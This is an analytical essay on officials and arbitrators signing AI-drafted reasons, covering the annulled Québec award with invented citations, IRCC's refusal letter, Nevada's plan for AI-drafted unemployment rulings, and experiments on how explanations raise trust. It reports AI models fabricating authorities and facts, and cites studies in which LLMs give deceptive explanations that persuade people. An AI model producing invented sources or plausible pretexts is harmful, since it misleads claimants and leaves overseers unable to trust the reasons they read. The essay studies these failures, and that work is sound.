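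Osman and the association argued that a contract clause could not shorten the three years that Québec law allows for bringing a claim. The arbitrator replied that courts accept such clauses if they are clear and freely negotiated. The only authorities he cited in his own analysis were an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the other four authorities did not exist. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases.

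Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award in April 2026. A Québec court may not annul an award for an error of law, so he had to find a serious breach of the agreed procedure. He reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator expect that person to decide. He added that, as judges know, people often discover a first impression was wrong when they try to write reasons for it. An arbitrator may therefore consult colleagues and use researchers, clerks and translators, but must not delegate writing the reasons.

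The health authority objected that no expert had testified that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan answered that a civil court needs proof only on a balance of probabilities. He concluded from the invented authorities that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

It is hard to dispute that the arbitrator failed to review what the AI wrote, since looking up any one of the citations would have exposed the problem. The evidence that he delegated the decision is weaker. He had heard both sides for half a day, and may have decided the case himself and only then asked an LLM for authorities to support his view. If so, the AI supplied a post hoc rationale, written after he had decided but before he announced the decision.

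Sheehan also thought the breach had probably affected the result, because checking the authorities might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. That is also uncertain, because Sheehan cited a real decision from 2012 in which Québec's Court of Appeal upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a building contract against the same objection. A careful arbitrator could still have relied on it to dismiss the claim. But another arbitrator had reached the opposite result on the same question, so Osman had a fair case for a new hearing. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

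Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reads it as adding AI to the parties, lawyers and tribunal staff who may not write a decision-maker's reasons. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* puts more weight on the invented authorities and notes that the use of AI was not itself the issue. Blake is right that Sheehan forbade delegating the reasons, but Sheehan also wrote that an award need not be set aside just because the arbitrator used AI as a drafting tool, for example if the use was minimal or concerned a minor point.

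The judgment does not say when a court may ask decision-makers how they used AI. In Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up*, the Canadian law professor Paul Daly suggests that when a decision contains invented sources or other signs of AI, a court might set aside the usual secrecy of deliberation and require an explanation, including the prompts. His suggestion resembles the American rule on questioning officials, which also requires evidence of impropriety first. Both have the weakness that decision-makers who leave no visible signs will not have to explain anything.

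### When the text contains no errors

If the LLM had cited the 2012 decision correctly, the arbitrator could have signed the award without reading it and nobody would have known. If 100 arbitrators each sign an AI draft unread, and one draft in ten contains an invented source, the parties can expose ten of the arbitrators. If a better model invents a source in only one draft in a hundred, the parties can expose only one, although all 100 still signed without reading.

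Sheehan noted that a court, on appeal or judicial review, might uphold a decision that contains no error or is otherwise reasonable despite a breach of procedure, but he left open whether an error-free decision should survive. Courts may never need to settle the point, because errors usually provide a simpler ground for setting the decision aside. In November 2026, for example, Mach (2026) reported in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* on the case of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016, in which a Federal Court judge said that the phantom citation undermined the decision. Such a citation undermines a decision whether a person or an LLM invented it.

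Still, an official who signs an accurate draft without reading it acts on the LLM's recommendation rather than the considerations in the letter, as Fox apparently did with the grants. The letter can therefore be correct about the claimant's savings and the legal limit without giving the official's actual reason. This matters most when the case depends on a judgment, such as whether the claimant had a good reason for leaving her job.

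### Job duties that Kémy Adé never had

Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a research fellow at McMaster University when she applied for permanent residence in Canada. The immigration department (IRCC) refused her application in February 2026 because her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. According to Powell (2026), in *Immigration Corner*, the refusal letter described her work as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done or claimed to have done such work.

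In the letter, IRCC disclosed that it had used generative AI to review the application and said that an officer had verified all the generated content. Reporters believed it was the first refusal in which IRCC had acknowledged using generative AI. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) adds that, according to IRCC, a human officer made the decision and generative AI played no role in the decision-making. The applicant's lawyer asked IRCC to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

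The department seems to distinguish between describing a file and deciding it. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister dated about two weeks before the refusal, states that the department does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". It also lists "creating summaries" among the department's uses of generative AI. But if a summary describes a biologist as an electrician and the officer believes it, the officer will refuse her, even if the software recommends nothing. Kiefel's objection to summaries applies directly, because the officer would be considering somebody else's account of the application.

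We don't know that this happened. The officer may have checked the text against the wrong file, or not checked it at all. In any of these cases, the promise of verification meant little, because anyone who compared the letter with Adé's description of her job would have seen the mistake.

The refusal letter was still more useful to her than the usual boilerplate, because it was specific enough for her to see what was wrong and get the file reopened. If the officer had written only that her duties did not match the claimed experience, she would have had to guess at the problem and might have spent months collecting better reference letters. The officer may also really have refused her because he wrongly believed she wired control panels, in which case the letter accurately stated his reason.

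### Five-minute rulings in Nevada

In Nevada, people can appeal a decision about unemployment benefits to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the state's 2024 plan to have a Google AI system draft these rulings. The system would read the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a result with its own analysis. A referee would then sign or revise the draft. Pasquale quotes a report that the state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

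A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that this saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". Another warned that a court could not substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. If the system invented a fact and a referee signed the draft, a judge might be unable to correct the error.

By March 2026 the state still had not launched the system, though the department planned to do so within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests on old appeals, the system had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. The department's director said both faults were fixed, but that training it to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought". The pandemic backlog that had prompted the project had by then subsided.

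The department now expects human review to add 10 to 30 minutes. A ruling that used to take three hours would take 15 to 35 minutes. But the department also says some rulings take only 10 minutes without AI. The new process would make those slower unless referees skipped most of the review.

Whether half an hour is enough depends on who reviews the draft. A referee who has just questioned the witnesses already has a view of the case and can compare the draft with it. Someone who missed the hearing would need more than half an hour just to read a long transcript. Even the referee who held the hearing is in Ben's position, not Anna's, if she sees the recommendation before writing down her own conclusion.

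The contract requires a success rate of 90%, which means that state workers agree with the system's decision nine times in ten. Suppose the system drafts 1,000 rulings and 100 reach the wrong result. Referees who examine every case properly should change about 100. If they change only 20, at least 80 wrong rulings have gone out with a human signature. The success rate also measures only results, so a draft that reaches the right result under the wrong law could count as a success.

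Evidence of rubber-stamping in a single case is harder to find. Daily Hive, a Canadian news site, quotes a lawyer who found refusal reasons with the same timestamp as the processing of the application. In *Ilyas*, the Federal Court was not persuaded by a similar coincidence, and an officer could have read the file before opening the software. The health authority had cited the Canadian cases about Chinook to defend the arbitrator, but Sheehan read them narrowly, pointing out that the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision.

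### Rules and policies that AI drafts

An official who issues a rule must justify it to everyone it binds, usually at much greater length than a refusal requires. The US Department of Transportation has planned to draft rules with Google's LLM Gemini, and a proposal for deregulatory drafts would allow 12 minutes of human review. A person reading 250 words a minute can read 3,000 words in that time, without opening any of the studies or public comments. That may be enough time to correct the prose of a short draft, but not to examine the case for repealing a safety rule.

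Cary Coglianese, an American law professor, explains why the reasons in such a draft might fail in court. In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, he asks ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit on ozone in the air. It recommends lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gives plausible reasons. Coglianese argues that the agency could not lawfully base a rule on that answer. Under the *State Farm* test, officials would have to review the evidence on health, compare other possible limits, including the current one, and explain their choice.

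Coglianese objects only to untested AI answers. An agency can check a tool that does the same task many times, such as sorting applications, by comparing its results with known outcomes or with human decisions. If the tool does better than people, he thinks that the agency may rely on it and that deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. But an agency sets only one national ozone limit, so nobody can calculate how often a tool sets it correctly. Officials can validate the tool's recommendation only by doing the usual analysis of costs and effects.

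But an LLM could draft that analysis too. Coglianese's standard requires the agency to have good grounds for the policy and to take responsibility for it. If the studies were real, the calculations sound and the alternatives properly compared, the rule would seem to meet that standard even if the head of the agency had read only a short briefing. It would not meet Pasquale's standard, because he wants a person to have thought the policy through.

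DOGE's review of Department of Veterans Affairs contracts lacked both. As Coglianese describes it, staff asked an LLM which contracts did not directly support patient care and treated those as candidates for cancellation. The list apparently included contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says".

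A federal court has since examined a policy whose sources looked AI-generated. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that programmes it funds to prevent teenage pregnancy must teach "body literacy", an understanding of how healthy bodies function. The department supported the idea with seven footnotes. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a lawyer for the challengers found that two of the cited articles did not exist. Three other footnotes gave real authors but the wrong journals, and the real articles did not support the department's claims. One of these, cited on adolescents' decisions, was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners.

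In *Hennepin County v. HHS*, Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but did not find that anyone had used AI. He accepted that the department could form its own views on teenage pregnancy, but said it could not impose grant conditions that were unreasonable, unexplained or not intended by Congress. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the money for programmes already proven effective, and the department itself had noted a "near absence" of body literacy standards nationwide.

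The doubtful footnotes therefore appeared where the department most needed evidence and had little. This suggests that officials chose the policy first and looked for support afterwards, much as Wilbur Ross's staff looked for a reason to ask about citizenship. Cooper's opinion does not establish that order of events or who wrote the footnotes. The challengers could expose the footnotes because anyone can look up an article, but it is much harder to check whether officials believed that real articles supported their policy.

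### Better reasons than the official could write

Daly is more optimistic than Pasquale about AI in government. He thinks an LLM could help officials give reasons that are "even more justified, transparent and intelligible" than those they could write alone. For example, in *Khosravi*, the Canadian visa case about the hotel management course, the officer's reasons lacked perhaps one sentence. An officer who had read the file could dictate the missing point in a few words, and an LLM could turn it into a clear paragraph that cites the right page of the study plan.

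Daly warns that a lazy decision-maker may let the AI decide, and he treats the Québec award as an example, because the parties had appointed the arbitrator, not ChatGPT. He and Pasquale would therefore both condemn Carla. They differ more over Anna, who decided for herself but let the LLM write the reasons. Pasquale thinks that in many cases a human should articulate the reasons, while Daly's essential condition is that the official makes the decision.

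Liu's experiments on Chinese judges partly support each of them. Deliberation helped about as much as writing, so Anna may lose little if she actually thinks the case through. But delegating the writing did harm, which is a concern for an official who forms a quick impression and then asks an LLM to defend it, because the LLM will not get stuck as judges sometimes do when they can't write an opinion that supports their conclusion.

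Improving the justification can also make the reasons less faithful. Suppose a visa officer refuses an applicant only because her savings are too low, and asks an LLM to write a well-justified refusal letter. The LLM adds that she has travelled little and has weak family ties at home. Both points are true, so the officer leaves them in. The applicant may then try to answer all three reasons, although only her savings led to the refusal.

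A judge would find this letter easier to uphold than a bare "insufficient assets", because an LLM given the file and the law can produce the coherent chain of reasoning that *Vavilov* requires. AI-written reasons can therefore make a decision harder to challenge without improving it. Daly's argument is strongest when the official gives the LLM her own grounds and deletes whatever she did not rely on.

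### Clerks and staff who draft

Officials and judges have long signed text that other people wrote. Law clerks draft opinions, civil servants draft ministers' letters, and Canadian judges may incorporate a party's submissions into their own reasons. The US Supreme Court held in 1936, in an earlier round of the *Morgan* litigation, that whoever decides must consider the evidence, but it allowed subordinates to sift and analyse it first. If these practices are acceptable, it is not obvious why signing an LLM's draft should be different.

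Pasquale gives two answers. The first, and weaker, is that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while an LLM only predicts the next word and cannot feel what a refusal would mean to the person who receives it. We can test whether an LLM's legal analysis is sound, but we can infer little about that from how it produces text. And if the judge never reads the file, a clerk's sympathy for the claimant cannot replace the judge's.

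His second answer is that the comparison is irrelevant, because the law requires decision-makers to engage with the case themselves, whoever wrote the draft. This is more convincing, but it applies equally to drafts by human staff, such as the summary in *Tickner*. Anyone who accepts the argument must also condemn a minister who signs a civil servant's letter without reading it. Some scholars would not go that far. Pasquale cites Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes be justified because it lets overworked officials reach decent decisions without using too many resources.

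The practical differences, most importantly speed, are a better reason for treating LLMs with more caution. If a draft takes three hours, two clerks working eight-hour days give a judge about five drafts a day, so she can spend an hour and a half on each. A system that needs five minutes per draft can produce 96 a day. If her office expects her to keep up, she has five minutes for each one, and that pressure can make her stop reading the files even if nobody tells her to.

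A judge can also tell a clerk how she intends to rule before the clerk starts writing, and question the clerk afterwards about what the draft leaves out. An official can do both with an LLM, though its answers about its own reasoning may be unreliable. Under Nevada's plan, however, the system recommends a result before the referee has recorded one. The state could keep most of the time savings by having the referee enter her conclusion and main grounds first.

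Clerks now use LLMs as well. Pasquale mentions two American federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft court orders. The orders misquoted state law, attributed invented quotations to defendants and referred to people unconnected to the case. The judges had relied on the ordinary practice of letting staff draft, which depends on at least the drafter having read the file.

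## Whether stated reasons create false confidence

An official who signs an AI draft unread could at least have opened the file. The person who receives the letter, and anyone else who hears about the case, usually has only the text to go on. This suggests an argument that a duty to give reasons can do harm by creating false confidence, which is trust in a decision, or a sense of understanding it, beyond what the stated reasons warrant:

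1. Readers trust a decision more when it comes with reasons.
2. Readers cannot tell true reasons from merely plausible ones.
3. AI makes plausible reasons nearly free.
4. So a duty to give reasons can raise trust without raising understanding.

A few cases would be enough to show that stated reasons can create false confidence. Whether a legislature should worry about this depends on how often it happens, which depends on how far each premise holds for people who read official letters.

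*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society's main systems as AI improves in small steps, without any sudden advance or hostile machine. False confidence might explain why people would fail to notice this loss. If government offices kept sending well-argued letters, citizens could still believe they controlled institutions they no longer understood.

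### Whether reasons raise trust

Popular accounts of the first premise often rely on a photocopier experiment. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people who were about to use the copier in a New York university library. An experimenter asked each person's permission to go first, giving some no reason, telling others "because I'm in a rush", and telling the rest "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason for going first, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies.

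When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. The empty reason increased agreement only when the request was small.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, found that a business book and a news report had left out that qualification. He also thinks the experiment was too small to trust, with only 15 or 16 people in each group that received the smaller request. Across both sizes of request, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few people.

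Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran more experiments at copying machines with partly different wording and did not reproduce the result. People were less willing to give way to someone who did not want to wait than to someone who felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

If the original pattern is real, empty reasons would be more likely to satisfy the people who are supposed to oversee an office than the people it refuses. A refused visa applicant has a lot to lose by accepting a bad reason, and so has a strong motive to read the letter critically. A legislator or newspaper reader who sees the same letter loses nothing by accepting the reason.

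Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight. The app gave ten of them no explanations and told another ten how it used her details to calculate calories and nutritional values. It gave the remaining ten empty explanations, such as that it needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

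Only two of the ten people who saw no explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. When the app recommended salad for a woman's lunch, nobody without explanations chose it for her, but four people in each of the other groups did. Eight of the ten who saw empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of the ten who saw real ones. This is false confidence in both senses, but the study was very small and all the participants had a background in computing.

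Other researchers have found the reverse. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost at Eurovision and showed them an AI's prediction. Fewer people followed the prediction when it came with a plausible but bogus explanation than when it came with none. People tended to follow their own intuition, which they may trust more about songs than about calories. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software that acts on explicit beliefs and goals, trust was lower with full explanations than with none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complex.

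The best evidence for the first premise is a preregistered experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In it, 308 adults in the United States answered hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They also saw an LLM's answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers produced the explanations for these answers by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, much as an official might ask it to defend a refusal.

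Adding an explanation to an LLM's answer raised participants' agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high because the study used questions that most people get wrong. Explanations had a larger effect on whether participants had follow-up questions. When the LLM was wrong, 65.3% of participants had one if it gave no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it did. This is a concern for a duty to give reasons, which is supposed to help people contest decisions.

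The first premise therefore holds fairly well for fluent text on subjects that readers know little about. It is less reliable when readers already have opinions, as a refused applicant usually does about her own case.

### Whether readers can tell true reasons from plausible ones

Participants in the same experiment rated how well each explanation justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. But participants noticed some contradictions. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, 69.7% agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

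*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people saw news headlines or trivia, with verdicts and explanations from GPT-3, an early LLM. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and people who tended to reflect before answering were not reliably less susceptible. People did find an explanation less credible if its facts did not support its conclusion, but this does not help them detect a pretext built on true and relevant facts.

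People can be persuaded even on subjects they know well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), LLM-written arguments raised or lowered people's ratings of how plausible an answer was on questions that needed only common sense.

People judge explanations better when they can compare several. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with an LLM's help. The LLM sometimes deliberately gave a false explanation for its suggestion. Participants trusted responses with false explanations as much as the others when they rated them one at a time, but placed them lower when they ranked several side by side. A refused applicant can't make that comparison because they get only one letter.

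In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates math and science exam problems that most of them could not solve. Each person saw eight answers from an AI model, half of them wrong, and earned money for judging them correctly. Explanations that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%.

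In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 6 percentage points without explanations and by 16 points with such explanations. These figures do not quite support their conclusion that the explanations persuade without informing, though neither gap is precise because each group had only 25 people. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer seem to have helped more, since people then accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, a gap of 20.8 points.

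Another of their results bears more directly on the second premise. They asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes to 83.0% of the explanations that argued for the answer, but to only 56.5% of the texts that showed the model's own reasoning. A different model had written the arguments for the answer afterwards, without access to how the first model had worked, so they could only be guesses about its process.

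The clearest evidence against the second premise comes from questions that readers can work through. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with answers from an AI model that was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people rejected its answer and found the right one in 27.5% of cases without explanations and 47.5% with them. Explanations also raised people's overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own. But explanations did not help with visual puzzles. A logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while a written account of a visual pattern may be harder to check.

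Nearly all these studies test whether people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. An official letter also raises the question of whether the stated reason was the actual ground for the decision. The visa applicant can confirm from her own bank statement that she had 4,000 euros, but nothing in the letter can show her that the amount influenced the officer's decision. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people treated ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about LLMs, rejected that view.

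So the second premise is false for errors that readers can check with the information they have, but nearly true for the actual grounds of a decision. A true account of why an officer refused can have exactly the same wording as a false one.

### What a convincing letter is worth

We can use some invented numbers to see what happens when plausible reasons become cheap. Suppose a reader starts by thinking it equally likely that the letter states the actual ground or a false one. When officials write their own letters, readers find 90% of the true ones convincing but only 45% of the false ones, because it takes work to invent a reason that fits the file. Of 1,000 letters, 500 are true, and 450 of those are convincing. The other 500 are false, and 225 of those are convincing. A convincing letter should therefore raise the reader's belief from 50% to 67%:

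450 ÷ (450 + 225) = 0.67

Now suppose that officials use an LLM, and that 98% of true letters and 96% of false ones are convincing. That gives 490 convincing true letters and 480 convincing false ones, so a reader should be 50.5% confident (490 ÷ 970) that a convincing letter is true, barely more than the 50% she would assume without reading it. If she is still 67% confident, as before, she is overconfident by about 16 points. The number of false letters that convince people also more than doubles, from 225 to 480.

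Unconvincing letters also become less useful as a warning. Before the change, 325 of the 1,000 letters were unconvincing, and only 50 of those were true. Afterwards, only 30 are unconvincing, and 10 of those are true.

The harm depends on how honest officials already are. If 90% of letters state the actual ground, a reader should be 94.7% confident that a convincing letter does so before the change and 90.2% confident after it. A reader who does not adjust is therefore overconfident by less than five percentage points. AI-written letters are less worrying if officials rarely misstate their grounds, at least when the officials still supply those grounds themselves.

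These rates are made up, but something similar has happened to job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work. Before LLMs arrived, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who customised their applications, but afterwards they were not. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool on a large platform of this kind. Workers with access to the tool wrote letters that matched the job posts more closely, and the correlation between how well a letter matched the post and whether the employer replied fell by 52%.

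A tailored application used to be evidence of effort and ability. Similarly, a refusal letter that discusses the applicant's study plan has been evidence that an officer read the plan. An LLM can put the study plan and the bank balance into the letter without an official reading either. Stock paragraphs already let officials give reasons with almost no effort, but a careful reader could see that those were empty. The third premise is well supported if it means that AI makes specific, convincing reasons easy to produce.

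### What counts as understanding

The argument's conclusion is about whether people understand a decision, and their own sense of understanding is a poor guide to that, as the users of the nutrition app showed. A better test is whether they can predict how the office would decide similar cases, find any error in the decision, and identify what would change the result. The visa applicant who saved for a year and was refused again did not know what would change it.

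The experiments with exam problems and logic questions tested whether people could find errors, while Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether people could predict a model's answers. They told 28 volunteers how GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had answered a yes-or-no question, and asked them to guess its answer to a related one. The volunteers guessed first without the model's explanation and then with it.

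When volunteers saw the model's explanation, their average confidence in predicting its answer to a new question rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Guessing would score about 50%. Hong and Roth still count this as evidence that explanations help, though a gain this small could be due to chance. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but they could also mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred from it that the model would call police work dangerous.

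This result is about 5% of the possible improvement, well below the 11% to 37% that Mayne and colleagues found with AI models as the observers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions, but it suggests that an explanation can contain information that human readers fail to use. If so, software that reads many letters might learn more from them than an applicant could.

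In a study of 27 people solving visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also found that explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy. Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

The ability to say what would change the result is harder to test. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) had two AI models reason through simple arithmetic problems. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and recorded whether the model still wrote the same later sentence. Eighty people with university degrees saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the one whose removal changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In one problem, removing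 "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the later sentence, but removing a sentence that gave the numbers did not.

This test was unusually hard because deleting a sentence with the numbers from the chain of thought may change nothing when the model can still read them in the original problem. The result is good evidence that people cannot see from a chain of thought what influenced the model, but it is weaker evidence about letters. An applicant who reads "we expect 5,000 euros" in a letter has a definite answer about what would change the result, but she cannot tell whether that answer is true.

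### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people can check written reasons and use them against their author. Written reasons exposed the absurd classifications in the humanities grants case and the invented job duties in Kémy Adé's refusal, which a bare refusal would have hidden. So the second premise fails for factual mistakes and contradictions. The average reader's judgment is also not all that matters, since one lawyer who spots an invented fact can get a decision reopened.

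How much links to sources help depends on whether people open them. When Kim and colleagues added links to real sources, agreement with the LLM's wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2% without an explanation, and from 82.8% to 76.9% with one. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the LLM was wrong and had given sources, participants who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not.

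The reply does not challenge the first or third premise. It is also weakest against the most worrying letters, those that give a pretext but cite the right bank balance and the right rule, because they contain no error for the applicant to find.

Another reply is that an office conceals more by giving no reasons than by sending a misleading letter. An applicant who gets no reasons cannot correct a mistake or hold the office to what it said when it decides the next case. A supporter of the duty could accept all three premises and still use this reply to counter the suggestion that people would be better off without reasons.

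In the experiments, withholding explanations did not make people sceptical. Kim and colleagues found that participants accepted 78.2% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation. In the study by Palod and colleagues, 47.3% of the answers that people accepted without an explanation were wrong, the highest share in any group. However, people who get no reasons at least know that something is missing. Most of those who saw a bare answer wanted to ask a question, and a good explanation, true or false, removed that wish for many of them.

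The most hopeful reply is that readers will learn to discount fluent reasons. If they do, the first premise will gradually stop being true, and the conclusion will not follow even though AI has made plausible reasons easy to produce. Employers seem to have learned this quickly. Cui and colleagues report that the value of tailored letters fell immediately, and fell more among experienced employers, who turned to applicants' work histories instead.

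Experience with AI may help too. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when an AI suggestion was wrong and differed from a person's own choice, text explanations misled people without AI experience into accepting it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar-chart explanations still misled the experienced group in 59.0% of such cases, so experience was not a general protection.

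Employers can learn that a polished letter no longer predicts good work, because they hire repeatedly and see how people perform. Most readers of official letters don't get this feedback. A visa applicant may receive two or three letters in her life and never find out whether any of them gave the actual ground for the decision. Judges and immigration lawyers read thousands but seldom find out either, so they may learn to distrust AI-written letters in general without learning which ones to distrust.

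Discounting also leaves the reader with little information. In the example above, the reader who adjusts perfectly ends up at 50.5%, which is accurate but almost where she started. An honest officer can no longer show that he is honest by writing a good letter. Galdin and Silbert estimated the equivalent effect on freelancers by simulating a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before LLMs, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

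### Whether people would notice losing control

The argument about letters is not enough to support the claim about steering institutions, which also assumes that people judge their control over an institution mainly by how well it explains itself. None of these experiments tested that assumption. They lasted minutes or hours and concerned answers to questions, not government.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, by examining their mechanisms. False confidence in stated reasons could be one mechanism of gradual disempowerment. It is most plausible for bodies that supervise an office by reading what it writes. A parliamentary committee that reviews a sample of refusal letters each year might be reassured because the letters were getting clearer and better argued, while a model's unexamined preferences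 decided more of the cases.

But a legislature, unlike an applicant, can test a stated reason by changing the rule. Suppose the office regularly cites savings below 5,000 euros in its refusal letters, and legislators lower the requirement to 3,000. If savings were the actual reason, refusals should fall, mostly among people with savings between the two figures. If the office keeps refusing the same people but now cites their travel history, legislators have learned that savings were not the obstacle.

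## Ways to tie stated reasons to actual grounds

Legislators will seldom lower a savings requirement just to find out why an office refuses people. More practical measures require officials to state their actual grounds, preserve evidence of how they decided, or check their decisions without relying on the letters. Each measure misses some failures, and an office can comply with most of these measures as a formality.

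The differences are easier to see in an invented case. Rosa, a cleaner, left her job after her employer cut her hours from 35 a week to 12, and claimed unemployment benefit. People who leave a job are entitled to the benefit if they had "good cause" to leave. An LLM read her file, recommended refusal and drafted a letter giving the reason that she had not complained to her employer before leaving. That was true, but the file also contained a note that the office had refused an earlier claim of hers because of a missing form, and without that note the LLM would have recommended payment. An officer read the draft for two minutes and signed it.

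The reason in the letter is specific and accurate, and the office gave it when it announced the decision, so it would pass both the substitution test and the *Chenery* rule. It is also not a pretext, because the officer does not know that the note made a difference.

### Duties to state the true factors

The law could require the true reasons, as it already does for American lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give specific reasons when it turns someone down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation (*Comment for 1002.9*) requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone because of an old bankruptcy but cites her low income breaks this rule, even if her income would have justified the refusal.

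The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgment. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If her score falls in a grey band and a person refuses her after reading her file, the reasons must come from both stages. Under such a rule, the visa officer who refused nearly every red file would have had to cite nationality, or whatever else lowered the score. The officer who read red files line by line would have had to cite those factors as well as "insufficient assets".

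Even for a simple score, however, the "principal" factors depend on the method for picking them. The commentary accepts two comparisons, one with people who just passed and one with all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 75 points, and an applicant gets 20 for income, 10 for length of residence and 25 for her existing debts:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
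|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 28 |
| Debts | 25 | 32 | 35 |

She falls furthest behind on income and debts when compared with people who just passed, but on residence and income when compared with all applicants. A lender that lists two reasons could send her either pair, and only the first would prompt her to pay off her debts.

The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. So the duty targets false reasons such as pretexts, and does much less to limit boilerplate.

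A lender can easily comply when it can read the points off a table, but an LLM has no such table. If Rosa's office had this duty, it would have to tell her that the earlier refusal counted against her, and she could reply that it concerned only a missing form. But the office would first have to find out that the refusal had counted. If it just asked the LLM which factors mattered, it might get another plausible answer instead of the actual grounds, and the duty would become a formality.

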